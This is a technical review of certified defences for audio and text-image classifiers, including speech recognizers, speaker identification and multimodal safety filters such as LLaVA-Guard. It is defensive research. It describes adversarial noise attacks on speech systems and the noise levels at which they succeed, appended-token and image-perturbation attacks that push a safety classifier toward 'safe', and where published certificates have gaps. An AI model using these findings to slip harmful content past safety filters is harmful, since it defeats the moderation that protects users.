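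A distance in log-mel features has no fixed equivalent in the waveform. Reversing the sign of every sample leaves the features unchanged and sounds the same, but it moves the waveform by twice its own ℓ2 norm. In a pause, where a frequency band may contain almost no energy, a small change to the waveform can change the features a lot. Raising the band's energy from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶ takes very little sound, but it raises the natural logarithm by 9.2. An attacker could therefore push the features outside their certified radius by adding a faint hiss between two words, so an operator who worries about doctored recordings needs a certificate for the waveform.

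Software may also process the noisy copies before classifying them, for example by clipping, which limits values to a fixed range (usually −1 to 1), or by rescaling, which adjusts the volume. The certificate then applies to the processing step and the classifier together, much as it does when an image denoiser is used with a classifier. Park and colleagues describe clipping in a table as a change to the perturbation set, but their derivation shows that it changes the certified function and leaves the set the same. This change is a problem only if the operator certifies with the processing step and deploys the classifier without it.

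### Loudness and decibels

Engineers usually compare a disturbance with the recording it disturbs. For a recording x and added noise δ, the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB) is

20 · log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖).

At 20 dB, the recording is ten times the size of the noise, and at 40 dB it is a hundred times. Halving the noise adds about 6 dB. Park and colleagues convert a certified radius R to this scale by substituting it for ‖δ‖. A lower certified level is better because the certificate then covers louder noise.

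The conversion depends on how loud the recording is. A radius of 0.064 corresponds to 66 dB for a recording of size 126. For the same recording at a tenth of the volume, it corresponds to 46 dB. A paper that reports only the radius therefore leaves out how much noise the certificate covers relative to the speech.

Many systems first adjust the volume of each incoming recording, and an attacker's noise can influence that adjustment. Park and colleagues calculate the adjustment from the clean recording, which an operator under attack doesn't have. This difference hardly matters if the system sets the root mean square (RMS), a kind of average amplitude, to a fixed value, because setting two nearly identical recordings to the same RMS leaves the distance between them practically unchanged relative to their amplitude.

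Setting the highest peak to a fixed value is riskier because an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the peak sample, which makes the software scale down all the others. In a one-second clip whose peak is eight times its RMS, raising the peak by R shifts the whole waveform by about 16R. A certificate of radius R for the adjusted waveform may therefore guarantee a radius of only about R/16 for the original recording.

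### Results for keywords and everyday sounds

Park and colleagues ran tests on two collections of real recordings. They used 5,074 one-second test clips in 12 classes from Speech Commands, a collection of single spoken words. The other collection, ESC-50, contains five-second environmental sounds, such as sirens and barking dogs. The team trained a small network on slightly noisy waveforms and certified each clip with 10,000 noisy copies at an error level of 0.001.

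| Noise σ | Median radius | Speech Commands, certified | Median level | ESC-50, certified | Median level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.007996 | 92.3% | 84.0 dB | 68.7% | 91.0 dB |
| 0.005 | 0.015993 | 92.6% | 78.0 dB | 68.5% | 85.0 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.031986 | 92.7% | 71.9 dB | 68.2% | 78.9 dB |
| 0.02 | 0.063972 | 92.1% | 65.9 dB | 65.5% | 72.9 dB |

The percentages count every correctly labelled clip with a radius above zero, however small. They are therefore not certified accuracies at the median level.

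All the median radii equal 3.2σ, the largest radius that 10,000 unanimous votes can certify. This is why the two collections have the same median, 0.007996, at σ = 0.0025. For each median, at least half of the clips got the same label on every noisy copy, so the number of copies determined the median radius, and the classifier's own limit remains unknown.

The decibel levels imply that Park and colleagues set the RMS of every clip to 1, which makes the size of a clip the square root of its number of samples, about 126 for one second and 283 for five. The 7 dB gap between the two collections therefore comes entirely from clip length. Even the strongest noise, σ = 0.02, was 34 dB below the recordings and hard to hear, which probably explains why it reduced accuracy so little. Stronger noise might well have given larger radii.

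Smoothing the log-mel features at σ = 0.02 certified 68.4 percent of the ESC-50 clips, compared with 65.5 percent for smoothing the waveform. An operator who chose log-mel smoothing for its higher figure would get a certificate that doesn't cover changes to the waveform. The difference is also small, given that Park and colleagues report a spread of about 3 percentage points for the waveform figure. On Speech Commands, smoothing the waveform did slightly better.

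Clipping the noisy copies at σ = 0.0025 reduced the certified share from 92 to 80 percent on Speech Commands and from 69 to 54 percent on ESC-50. Park and colleagues calculate that clipping made the total change to the waveform 272 and 231 times as large as the added noise, respectively. Most of that change comes from clipping the recording itself, because ordinary speech at an RMS of 1 often goes beyond the range from −1 to 1. On Speech Commands, the change was about 68 percent of the size of the recording. An operator could avoid nearly all of this change by first turning the volume down until the peaks fit within the range.

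They report an even larger factor, 351, for rescaling to a fixed peak. This doesn't match their printed formula, which restores the recording's original peak and could enlarge the change about fivefold at most. The figure would fit a rule that sets every peak to 1.

### The certified noise compared with real attacks

Olivier and Raj cite targeted attacks from 2018, in which Carlini and Wagner made an undefended speech recognizer output sentences they had chosen by adding noise 30 to 40 dB below the speech. The best median certified level on Speech Commands, 66 dB, covers noise with an amplitude roughly 20 to 60 times smaller than in those attacks. The comparison is rough, because the Speech Commands system chooses among 12 labels for a one-second clip, while the attacked recognizer transcribes whole sentences.

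An attacker who only needs a wrong label can use fainter noise. *Learning to fool the speaker recognition* (2020) describes a trained attack model that made a speaker-identification network mislabel 99.2 percent of test recordings, with noise as much as 57.2 dB below the speech. That noise has less than three times the amplitude that a 66 dB certificate covers. An attack on a safety classifier is closer to this case, since it only has to change "unsafe" to "safe".

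The smoothing noise has to be much louder than the attacks it protects against. For a recording of N samples and a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies, the certified level in decibels is the level of the smoothing noise plus

20 · log₁₀(√N/3.2).

At 16,000 samples per second, this adds 32 dB for a one-second clip and 42 dB for a ten-second one. Certifying the one-second clip against attacks 40 dB below the signal therefore requires smoothing noise only 8 dB below the signal, or about 40 percent of its amplitude. The ten-second clip would need noise 2 dB louder than the speech.

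Longer recordings are harder to certify because steady noise of a given loudness has a larger ℓ2 size in them, while the certified radius still cannot exceed 3.2σ. For the "unsafe" label, the very low decision threshold that Delattre and colleagues use would raise this limit to 7.1σ and improve the certified level by about 7 dB.

### Why transcripts resist voting

A classifier with 12 labels can give thousands of noisy copies of a recording the same label, but a speech recognizer can produce an enormous number of sentences. Olivier and Raj rarely got the same transcript twice, even with their most stable models and noise 15 dB below the speech. A vote on whole sentences therefore seldom has a clear winner.

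Olivier and Raj therefore voted on words instead of sentences. They gave one recognizer's transcripts of 16 noisy copies of the input to ROVER, a program that the US standards agency NIST introduced in 1997 to combine the output of several recognizers. ROVER lines up the transcripts by when each word occurs and picks the most common word at each position.

They also tried two ways of reducing errors before the vote. One was a standard speech-enhancement filter that removes some of the noise from each copy, and the other was brief extra training on noisy speech. The table shows word error rates for DeepSpeech2 on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Without noise, the rate was 9.7 percent.

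| Method | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy copy | 27% | 63% |
| Majority vote on 100 whole transcripts | 27% | 69% |
| ROVER with 16 copies | 20% | 50% |
| Filter | 17% | 33% |
| Filter and ROVER | 14% | 26% |
| Training on noisy speech | 11% | 16% |
| Training on noisy speech and ROVER | 9% | 12% |

Voting on whole transcripts did not help, as expected. Training on noisy speech helped most, but operators who can't retrain the recognizer can use the filter instead. With the filter and ROVER, a newer Transformer-based recognizer had error rates of 8.1 and 15 percent, compared with 5.7 percent without noise.

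Olivier and Raj then attacked the defended DeepSpeech2 with full knowledge of the defence. The undefended recognizer had produced the attacker's chosen sentences at 27 dB. The version trained on noisy speech did so only at 14 dB with the lower noise setting and 8 dB with the higher one. At 8 dB, the attacker's noise was clearly audible and about nine times as large as against the undefended system.

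They also tested attacks meant only to garble the transcript. Noise 25 dB below the speech was enough to make the undefended recognizer's output useless, while the defended versions took louder noise, 10 to 15 dB below the speech.

All of this robustness is empirical. A better attack might succeed with less noise, and no certificate sets a minimum. ROVER makes certification difficult because the Gaussian proof requires each vote to depend on only one noisy copy. ROVER aligns all the transcripts before counting, so each copy can affect how the others count. It also becomes impractically slow above about 50 copies, and even a unanimous ordinary vote of 50 copies certifies a radius of only 1.1σ.

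Other papers use the name "randomized smoothing" for defences that they test only with attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) adds Gaussian noise to a recognizer's input and notes that the theory covers only ℓ2 changes, though the defence also did well against ℓ∞ attacks in tests. According to Olivier and Raj, the defence transcribes a single noisy copy of the input, so it takes no vote across copies.

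In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) defended speaker recognition by combining random noise with a vocoder, a network that rebuilds speech from its spectral features. Average accuracy under attack was 93 percent, compared with 52 percent without a defence. The result is more credible because the attacker knew the defence, but it was still measured only on particular attacks.

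### Certificates for identifying speakers

Speaker identification is a more promising target for certification because the output is one name from a fixed list. At least one attempt predates *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (2025), in which Korzh, Karimov and colleagues describe their certificates as the first for this task. The earlier paper, *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019), used a smoothed classifier to determine the speaker's gender and then chose only among speakers of that gender. Shortening the list multiplied the certified radius by 1.92 for men and 2.07 for women. The whole system gets this larger radius only if the gender classification is certified to at least the same radius.

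Korzh and colleagues certify a system that can accept new speakers without retraining. An encoder turns each recording into an embedding of length 1, and the system stores a reference vector for each speaker, the average of five embeddings. To identify and certify a new recording, the procedure works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to up to 100,000 copies of the recording and average their embeddings to get a vector g.
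2. Find the closest reference vector c₁ and the second closest c₂.
3. Calculate φ = ½ + ⟨g, c₁ − c₂⟩/(2‖c₁ − c₂‖), where the angle brackets stand for the dot product, and subtract an allowance for sampling error.
4. Report the speaker of c₁ with the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(φ).

Each noisy copy contributes a number between 0 and 1 to φ, so φ can replace the vote share in the Gaussian proof.

The main experiments used three-second clips from VoxCeleb, a large collection of celebrity speech, with 1,118 enrolled speakers and σ = 0.01. Without attacks, the two encoders identified the speaker in 95.0 and 88.3 percent of the recordings. Certifying a recording took about 120 seconds with the more accurate encoder and 30 seconds with the other. Korzh and colleagues report certified accuracy only in plots, which at this noise level end at radii between 0.003 and 0.006 (at most 0.6σ).

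They don't report how loud the recordings are, so these radii can't be converted to exact decibel levels. For a three-second clip, a perturbation at a radius of 0.004 would be about 69 dB below the recording if the recording's RMS were 0.05, and 75 dB below if it were 0.1.

The radii are small partly because φ is only ½ + ‖c₁ − c₂‖/4 even if g equals the speaker's reference vector exactly. This gives a radius of 1.05σ when the two reference vectors are at right angles, and less when the voices are similar. Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary vote on speaker labels certifies larger radii.

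Their theorem also has a gap, because it compares the closest speaker only with the second closest. Since φ divides by the distance between the two reference vectors, a speaker who is slightly further away can give a lower value if their voice differs more from the closest speaker's. Suppose the dot product of g with c₁ is 0.112 higher than with c₂ and 0.12 higher than with a third vector c₃, and that c₂ and c₃ are 0.4 and 1.2 away from c₁. Then φ is 0.64 for the second speaker and 0.55 for the third, which correspond to radii of 0.36σ and 0.13σ. One can construct an encoder that matches these numbers and switches to the third speaker after a change of only 0.15σ, well inside the radius that the theorem guarantees. Calculating φ for every other speaker and using the smallest value would close the gap.

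A separate problem is that the procedure calculates a confidence interval for each speaker, and all the intervals have to hold at once. Korzh and colleagues give the probability of an error as 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1) for K speakers, which is about 67 percent at their default settings of α = 0.001 and K = 1,118. The true rate is probably far lower because the intervals are conservative, but a certificate can't be based on a probable rate. Setting α to one in a million would reduce the error probability to about 0.1 percent. With 100,000 copies, this would increase the allowance subtracted from φ only from about 0.006 to 0.009, and the intervals for the distances would widen by a similar proportion.

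Neither problem would be serious for a safety classifier that used the same design with one reference vector for harmful recordings and one for harmless ones. The closest vector would be compared with only one other, and the probability of error at α = 0.001 would be about 0.3 percent.

Korzh and colleagues got better results with longer recordings. They say this is because noise of a given ℓ2 size distorts a longer recording less, relative to the speech. In actual attacks, the systems withstood much larger changes than the certificates cover, though Korzh and colleagues warn that stronger attacks exist.

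A certificate for one recording doesn't extend to another recording of the same person. The method also can't certify speaker verification, which checks whether a caller's voice belongs to the person they claim to be, and it doesn't protect against deepfakes.

### Erasing parts of a recording

The suffix form of erase-and-check works on a waveform, but removing one sample at a time takes 16,001 checks to cover one second of added sound. An operator can reduce this to 11 by erasing in steps of a tenth of a second. One of the shortened versions then contains none of the attacker's sound and is missing less than a tenth of a second of the original.

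The proof now requires the base classifier to flag every version of the original recording with such a piece missing from the end. There are 1,600 possible versions, which an operator can test in advance for each harmful recording in a test set. The certified accuracy against appended sound is the share of these recordings for which the classifier flags every version.

Sound inserted in the middle of a recording is harder to remove because the defender doesn't know where it starts. For a ten-second recording that may include up to one second of inserted sound, trying every block of samples would take about 2.4 billion checks. If blocks start and end on tenths of a second and last up to 1.1 seconds, 1,046 checks are enough. One of these checks removes the whole insertion along with less than 0.2 seconds of the original speech around it, so the base classifier has to tolerate losing that much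 speech.

The order of processing matters here too. If the system sets the volume before erasing anything, a loud insertion makes the rest of the recording quieter, and removing the insertion doesn't restore the original. Lossy compression has a similar effect because it can alter the samples next to the insertion. The operator should erase first and then adjust the volume of each shortened version, but may be unable to undo compression by the sender or the platform.

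False alarms may be frequent because a short gap can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The warning "You should never mix bleach with ammonia" becomes dangerous advice if the erased block contains the word "never". The classifier processes more than a thousand versions, so some are likely to have this kind of gap.

Erasing time segments doesn't help against noise laid over the whole recording, for the same reason that deleting pixels doesn't help with images. If the noise covers only one second, erasure can remove it, but it also removes the speech underneath. As with patches on images, the certificate then requires the base classifier to recognize the harmful request whichever one-second stretch is missing. A short request may fail this requirement because its only harmful word falls within one second.

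### No certified audio safety classifier yet

Nobody appears to have published a certificate for an audio safety classifier, or for an audio-language model, which takes sound as input and answers in text. The only earlier certified work on audio that Park and colleagues name is in speech recognition and speaker recognition. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) cites Smooth-Guard, a defence for multimodal models that adds noise to the input and clusters the results. The Gaussian proof doesn't automatically cover such a method, because the clusters, like ROVER's alignments, depend on all the noisy copies together.

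For spoken requests, the most direct way to get a certificate is to vote on the verdicts a text classifier gives to a speech recognizer's transcripts, since the transcripts themselves then don't have to agree. Olivier and Raj's results allow a rough estimate of what this could achieve. Their trained recognizer, with ROVER, had a word error rate of about 12 percent under noise that they put at 7 to 11 dB below the speech. That level is uncertain, because they give 10 to 14 dB for noise with half the amplitude, a difference of 3 dB where there should be 6.

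If the noise were 10 dB below the speech and the text classifier flagged all 10,000 transcripts of a ten-second request, the certified level would be about 52 dB. The very low decision threshold would improve this to 45 dB. The certificate would then cover noise with about one-half to one-sixth the amplitude of the noise in the 2018 attacks, compared with 1/20 to 1/60 for the keyword classifier.

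This estimate optimistically assumes a unanimous vote. Each copy goes through the recognizer alone, without ROVER's corrections, and a few badly garbled transcripts would reduce the radius. The procedure would also need 10,000 transcriptions for every recording. The certificate would cover only noise added to one recording of the request, and an attacker could repeat the same words in another voice or accent.

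## Certifying text and images together

The certificates for images and recordings cover an attacker who changes one input and leaves everything else fixed. But someone who uploads a captioned picture can change the picture and the caption at the same time. Protection against that requires a joint certificate, which covers simultaneous changes to two or more input channels. Researchers have published a few since 2024, for driving, recognizing emotions in video and, in one case, a safety classifier.

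### Harm that appears only in combination

Delattre and colleagues define harm as interaction-only when the same classifier labels the text without the image safe, the image without the text safe, and the two together unsafe. One of their test cases includes the caption "Look how many people love you", which would be kind over a photograph of a cheering crowd but insulting over one of an empty desert. Neither the caption nor the desert photograph is hateful alone.

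Separate text and image classifiers cannot detect this kind of harm. They label both the text and the image "safe" for the crowd and for the desert, so any rule that combines their verdicts must give both captioned pictures the same label. If that label is "unsafe", the rule also flags every harmless captioned picture. Improving the separate classifiers would not help, because their verdicts are already correct, and certifying them would only guarantee that those verdicts stay "safe". The operator has to certify a classifier that takes the text and the image together.

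### Why two radii do not combine

Suppose an operator smooths such a classifier by running it on many copies of each text-image pair, with noise added to both the text and the image in every copy, and taking the majority vote. The image noise has σ = 1, and the text noise masks each token with probability 0.75. On one harmful pair, 90 percent of the votes are "unsafe". If an attacker changes one token, that token is visible in a quarter of the copies, so the edit can lower the "unsafe" share by at most 25 percentage points.

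If only the image changes, the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28. If only the text changes, the vote share stays at 0.65 or more after one edit, which certifies one edit. If both change, the guarantee covers one edit together with an image change of up to Φ⁻¹(0.65) = 0.385. This radius is smaller than 1.28 because the image radius depends on the vote share, which the edit may lower from 0.90 to 0.65.

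Applying the two bounds in sequence gives a valid proof, although Delattre and colleagues do not present it. The text bound limits how far the edit can lower the share, and the Gaussian bound then starts from that lower share. Both bounds must apply to the same jointly smoothed classifier, so a radius from a classifier that adds noise only to images cannot be combined with one from a classifier that adds noise only to text.

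The result is loose and depends on whether the image change or the text edit is counted first. If the image changes first, the share after a change of size r is at least Φ(1.28 − r), and the edit then lowers it by up to 0.25. The share therefore stays above one half as long as r is below 0.61. Both orders describe the same attack, so the operator can claim the larger radius.

Even 0.61 is too low, because each step assumes a different worst-case classifier. In the text-first order, the worst case for the edit is that every copy showing the changed token is classified as "safe". The remaining "unsafe" votes, 65 percent of the total, then all come from the 75 percent of copies that hide the token. Among those copies, the "unsafe" share is 87 percent. Changing the image is less likely to overturn that majority than an even 65 percent across all copies. A tight joint certificate has to compute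 the worst case for both changes at once.

### Keeping a random part of each channel

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes its method as the first certified defence for multimodal models. The method treats each channel as a list of basic elements, such as pixels, video frames or sound samples. For each vote, it classifies the input using only a small random selection of elements from each channel. The operator sets the size of the selection separately for each channel.

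The perturbation set allows the attacker to modify, add or delete up to r₁ elements in the first channel and r₂ in the second, by any amount. Suppose channel i has nᵢ elements, of which each copy keeps kᵢ. The probability that a copy contains none of the modified elements is

ρ = product over all channels of C(nᵢ − rᵢ, kᵢ) / C(nᵢ, kᵢ).

Such copies look the same before and after the attack, so the leading label can lose at most a share 1 − ρ of the votes, and the runner-up can gain at most the same share. Apart from a small rounding term, the theorem certifies the verdict if the leading label is ahead by at least 2(1 − ρ).

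In the audio-visual experiment, the system had to recognize which of seven emotions actors expressed as they spoke in 3.6-second clips from the RAVDESS collection. Each clip has 108 video frames and 79,380 audio elements, and each copy kept 5 frames and 1,000 audio elements. With 100 copies, Wang and colleagues certified more than 40 percent of the test clips against modifications to eight elements in each channel, while a baseline that pooled both channels into one list before sampling certified none.

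The audio has 79,380 elements in 3.6 seconds, so each element is a single sample at 22,050 samples per second. Eight audio samples last about a third of a millisecond, which is a faint click at most, while eight video frames last about a quarter of a second. Noise over the whole recording changes all 79,380 audio elements, far more than the certificate covers.

Certified accuracy dropped to zero at ten modified elements per channel. By the formula, ρ is then about 0.54, so the leading label has to be ahead by 0.93. Even a unanimous vote of 100 copies establishes a lead of only about 0.83 at the experiment's error level, so no clip could have passed. The pooled baseline needed a lead of about 0.92 at eight elements, so the number of copies also contributed to its zero certified accuracy. Wang and colleagues confirm that more copies increase certified accuracy.

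Additions and deletions are easier to certify than modifications, because a modification both removes an old element and introduces a new one. With ten elements per channel, certified accuracy stayed above 40 percent for additions and above 60 percent for deletions. The theorem requires leads of 0.78 for these additions and 0.46 for these deletions.

A second experiment used a colour image and a depth image of a street scene to label each pixel as road or not. MMCert again did better than the pooled baseline at every budget. When the attacker could change more of the depth image, keeping fewer depth pixels and more colour pixels helped.

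In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) certify a different kind of joint change. A self-driving car may combine a camera with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. If the car ahead turns by a few degrees, the data from both sensors change. The researchers add Gaussian noise to both, with a separate σ for each, and certify detection of the car ahead against rotations and shifts. In a driving simulator, they reached 100 percent certified detection accuracy under rotation, about 25 percentage points more than with a single sensor. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how the sensor data change between the sampled angles. They checked this assumption by experiment but did not prove it.

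Neither method covers the usual attack on a captioned picture, in which the attacker changes a few words and adds faint noise to the whole image. The text budget is a number of tokens and the image budget is an ℓ2 distance, so a certificate against this attack has to handle two kinds of noise.

### One ratio for both channels

Delattre and colleagues presented hybrid randomized smoothing in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Each noisy copy has random token replacements or masks in the text and Gaussian noise in the image, drawn independently. As in the knapsack bound for text, the worst-case classifier puts its "unsafe" votes on the noisy copies with the lowest ratio of probability under the attacked input to probability under the original. Because the two kinds of noise are independent, the ratio for a noisy text z₁ and a noisy image z₂ is a product:

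γ(z₁, z₂) = γ₁(z₁) · γ₂(z₂)

For text alone, γ₁ takes only a few values (with masking, just 0 and 1). As a threshold on the ratio rises, the share of copies below it therefore increases in jumps. The required share p usually falls within a jump, so no threshold gives exactly p, and the solution has to include a fraction of a group of copies with the same ratio.

The Gaussian noise removes the jumps. The factor γ₂ varies continuously with the position of the noisy image along the direction of the attack, so it spreads every group of texts over a continuous range of ratios. Let r be the size of the image change, P(z₁) the probability that the original text produces z₁, and P′(z₁) the probability that the altered text does. The share of copies of the original with a ratio of at most t is

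F(t) = Σ P(z₁) · Φ( r/(2σ) + (σ/r) · ln(t/γ₁(z₁)) ),

where the sum runs over all noisy texts. This function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so exactly one threshold t gives F(t) = p. The lowest possible share of "unsafe" votes after the attack is then

V = Σ P′(z₁) · Φ( (σ/r) · ln(t/γ₁(z₁)) − r/(2σ) ).

The certificate holds if V is above the decision threshold τ.

Each term describes a flat cut through the space of images, like the one in the Gaussian proof, but the position of the cut depends on the noisy text. If the altered prompt rarely produces a text, the worst-case classifier labels nearly every noisy image paired with that text unsafe, and it labels fewer unsafe when the text is more common. Separate text and image certificates cannot represent this dependence, which Delattre and colleagues use to prove that such certificates do not combine in general.

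With masking, the formula simplifies. If each token is masked with probability β and the attacker changes d tokens,

V = βᵈ · Φ( Φ⁻¹((p − 1 + βᵈ)/βᵈ) − r/σ ).

In the earlier example, βᵈ is 0.75 and p is 0.90. The fraction inside Φ⁻¹, which is the share of "unsafe" votes among copies that hide the token, is 0.867. V stays above one half as long as r is below 0.68. This limit is larger than the 0.385 and 0.61 from applying the bounds in sequence, and no larger limit can be proved from the vote share alone. So a classifier with this vote share could fail after one edit and an image change of 0.7, even though each change is well within its separate limit.

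The formula gives the ordinary Gaussian radius when the text does not change, and the knapsack bound for text as the image change shrinks to zero.

### The procedure

For a given captioned picture and text budget d, the operator does the following:

1. Make n noisy copies of the pair, classify each one and compute a lower confidence bound p on the share of "unsafe" votes.
2. Group the possible noisy texts by their ratio γ₁. For random replacements, the ratio depends only on how many of the d positions differ from the original and how many differ from the altered text, so there are at most about d² groups.
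3. Choose a trial image radius r and search for the threshold t at which F(t) = p.
4. Calculate V. If it is above τ, try a larger r, and otherwise a smaller one.
5. Report the largest r that passed, together with d.

Repeating the search for other values of d gives a list of guarantees, such as "one token and an image change of 4" or "three tokens and an image change of 2". A larger r always lowers V, so the operator needs to check only the largest permitted image change. The searches round conservatively, so they can report a radius that is slightly too small but never too large. For the condition in the fourth step, implementers should follow the main theorem of Delattre and colleagues, because an appendix prints the inequality reversed.

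The method works for any mix of discrete and continuous data. In a test on census records with a simple linear classifier, it certified more than 30 percent of the records at a numerical radius of 1.9 when no category could change. When two categories could change, it certified no records beyond a radius of 0.75.

### Tests on hateful memes

The main test used LLaVA-Guard with a written policy that required it to judge the text, the image and their combination, and to answer "safe" when the intent was ambiguous. The policy stayed fixed, so the certificate does not cover changes to it. A denoiser cleaned each noisy image before classification.

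Delattre and colleagues built the test set from Hateful Memes, a 2020 collection of pictures with captions. They discarded captions that LLaVA-Guard flagged on their own, used an image editor to remove the printed caption from each picture, and checked that the remaining picture counted as safe. They then kept the 400 pairs that LLaVA-Guard labelled unsafe when picture and caption were combined. LLaVA-Guard therefore detects every pair in the set, so the results don't cover the hateful memes it misses.

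The attacker could append tokens to the caption and change the image within an ℓ2 budget. Random replacement with β = 0.25 supplied the text noise. Delattre and colleagues certified each pair with 10,000 copies at an error level of 0.01. On the 100 pairs for which at least one of the methods that cover text certified something, they report these averages:

| Method | Image radius | Appended tokens |
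|---|---|---|
| Noise on images only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Noise on text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Noise on both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

If the other 300 pairs count as zero, the averages for the joint method fall to about 0.94 and 0.77.

The table does not list the noise level, but it must be σ = 1.0. The only other level in these tests is σ = 0.5, at which even a unanimous vote certifies an image radius of at most 3.6, below the reported averages. The figure of 3.07 tokens also matches a separate result that Delattre and colleagues give for σ = 1.0.

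The averages only weakly support the conclusion in Delattre and colleagues' conference slides that the joint certificate loses little compared with the separate ones. The average image radius of 3.76 applies when the attacker appends only one token, so it does not hold at the same time as the 3.07 in the next column. At each input's largest certified text budget, the average image radius was 3.21.

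The difference between 3.99 and 3.76 is also smaller than the formulas predict for a single input. At σ = 1.0 and the same vote share, protecting against one appended token reduces the image radius by at least 0.7. The two averages must therefore reflect different vote shares or different inputs, so their difference does not measure how much joint protection reduces the radius.

Certified accuracy at particular budgets is more informative. With three appended tokens and an image change of 0.5, it was 38 percent at σ = 0.5 and 36 percent at σ = 1.0. Delattre and colleagues do not say whether these are percentages of the 400 pairs or of the selected 100, which could make a fourfold difference. With five or more appended tokens, almost nothing could be certified, even for very small image changes.

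The number of copies explains much of this. The table shows the largest image radius that 10,000 unanimous votes can certify at the test's settings. The radii come from the masking formula, which is nearly exact for random replacement too.

| Appended tokens | Largest provable image radius |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2σ |
| 1 | 6.5σ |
| 2 | 5.6σ |
| 3 | 4.6σ |
| 4 | 3.5σ |
| 5 | 1.7σ |
| 6 | none |

To certify five tokens at all, LLaVA-Guard may answer "safe" on at most two of the 10,000 copies.

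Stronger text noise raises the text budget but leaves fewer inputs with a certificate, as these results for σ = 1.0 show:

| β | Inputs with a certificate | Average tokens | Average image radius at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 2.29 | 4.99 |
| 0.25 | 71% | 3.07 | 3.21 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 4.00 | 3.24 |
| 1.0 | 41% | 8.00 | 4.57 |

The 8.00 in the last row is the largest budget tested, because none of the attacker's text survives the noise at β = 1.0. The unrounded percentages are all multiples of one seventeenth, so they cannot come from exactly 100 pairs. Delattre and colleagues also state that certification becomes vacuous above three tokens at σ = 1.0, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.07 tokens. The tables and the curves may come from different subsets.

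To test whether the results carried over, they ran the same procedure without retuning on MM-SafetyBench, a general collection of 1,680 test cases for multimodal models. About 126 of the cases, or 7.5 percent, involved interaction-only harm. On those, the average text budget was 3.62 tokens and the average image radius was 3.37. The small share suggests that an operator also needs the single-channel certificates, since most harmful cases in such a collection do not depend on the combination of text and image.

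### Where the caption ends

In these tests, the text noise affects only the tokens appended to the original caption. In practice, a filter receives one string of text with nothing marking which part the attacker added. Chen and colleagues applied noise to everything after the first ten tokens for this reason. An operator who does not know where the caption ends would have to do something similar, which would also damage the caption.

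Applying noise to the whole text could severely reduce detection. With σ = 1.0 and β = 0.25, the smoothed classifier detected 91 percent of harmful pairs when the noise affected only appended tokens, but 33 percent when it affected the whole text. At σ = 0.5, the figures were 94 and 34 percent. Image noise reduced detection much less. Without text noise, detection stayed at about 90 percent even at σ = 1.0.

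The certificates also shrink if the attacker can replace words in the caption. In that setting, the average text budget was 1.02 tokens with noise on text only and 0.33 with noise on both channels. Delattre and colleagues point out that replacing "love" with "hate" in the caption about how many people love you can change the verdict. As with short text prompts, a large certificate against replacements would often be wrong.

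### What the low threshold does to the results

All of these results use the decision threshold τ = 0.000046, which accounts for nearly all of the average image-only radius of 3.99. At σ = 1.0, an input has an image radius of 3.91 if half of its noisy copies get an "unsafe" vote, whereas majority voting would give it a radius of zero. An input with the average radius needs an "unsafe" share of 53 percent, and its radius under majority voting would be 0.08.

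In an appendix, Delattre and colleagues write that the threshold requires a classifier highly confident in its "unsafe" verdict. This is true for changes to the text, where at β = 0.25 certifying one appended token requires more than 75 percent of the votes and certifying three requires more than 98 percent. But for changes to the image alone, four "unsafe" votes out of 10,000 are enough to put the lower confidence bound above the threshold.

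At this threshold, even rare errors on noisy copies cause false alarms. If LLaVA-Guard wrongly flags one in a thousand noisy copies of an ordinary captioned holiday photograph, the false alarm is itself certified, with an image radius of about 0.8 at σ = 1.0.

Nobody has reported how often false alarms occur with captioned pictures. The accuracy figures in the appendix of Delattre and colleagues come from harmful pairs, so they measure missed detections, not false alarms. The paper mentions a check that Gaussian noise alone did not lead to "unsafe" verdicts, but gives no rate. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the threshold, chose it by testing harmless text prompts from MTBench, a chatbot benchmark, without any images. They caution that this calibration is not an independent estimate of the false alarm rate.

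The value matches the upper 99 percent confidence bound for 100,000 copies with no "unsafe" votes, and probably comes from it. Before using this threshold, an operator should measure false alarms on a large set of harmless captioned pictures, with at least 100,000 copies of each.

Raising the threshold to one half would reduce false alarms, but it would also remove the text guarantee, since a majority vote cannot certify even one changed token at β = 0.25.

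### An attack and a rival method

Delattre and colleagues also attacked the smoothed classifier directly. Their attack alternates between improving the appended text and the image noise to increase the share of "safe" votes. On 20 pairs, with the attacker limited to the certified budgets, that share reached about 74 percent. It hardly changed when they tripled the image budget, and rose to 90 percent when they allowed four extra tokens.

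In one place, the paper describes the 74 percent as the fraction of trials in which the attack crossed the threshold. That would mean most certificates were false, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that none was violated. The figure makes sense only as the share of "safe" votes. The attack did not break the certificate, because that share would have to exceed 99.995 percent for the certificate to fail.

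The test could hardly have found a violation, though, because the attack estimated the share from 1,000 noisy copies, and telling 99.995 percent from 100 percent takes tens of thousands. The test did show that an attacker within the certified budgets can turn most of the votes to "safe", so a filter that used the same noise but decided by majority would let these memes through.

For comparison, they tried MMCert-style subsampling on about 100 of the pairs. The average "unsafe" share fell from 100 to 12 percent when each copy kept half of the text tokens and half of the image patches, and to 1.8 percent when each copy kept 5 percent. No pair could be certified at either setting, or when the copies kept all of one channel and 20 percent of the other.

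A hateful meme often depends on one word and one detail of the picture. If each survives with probability 0.5, both survive in only a quarter of the copies. Emotional cues in a video clip are much more redundant because almost any few frames show the actor's face.

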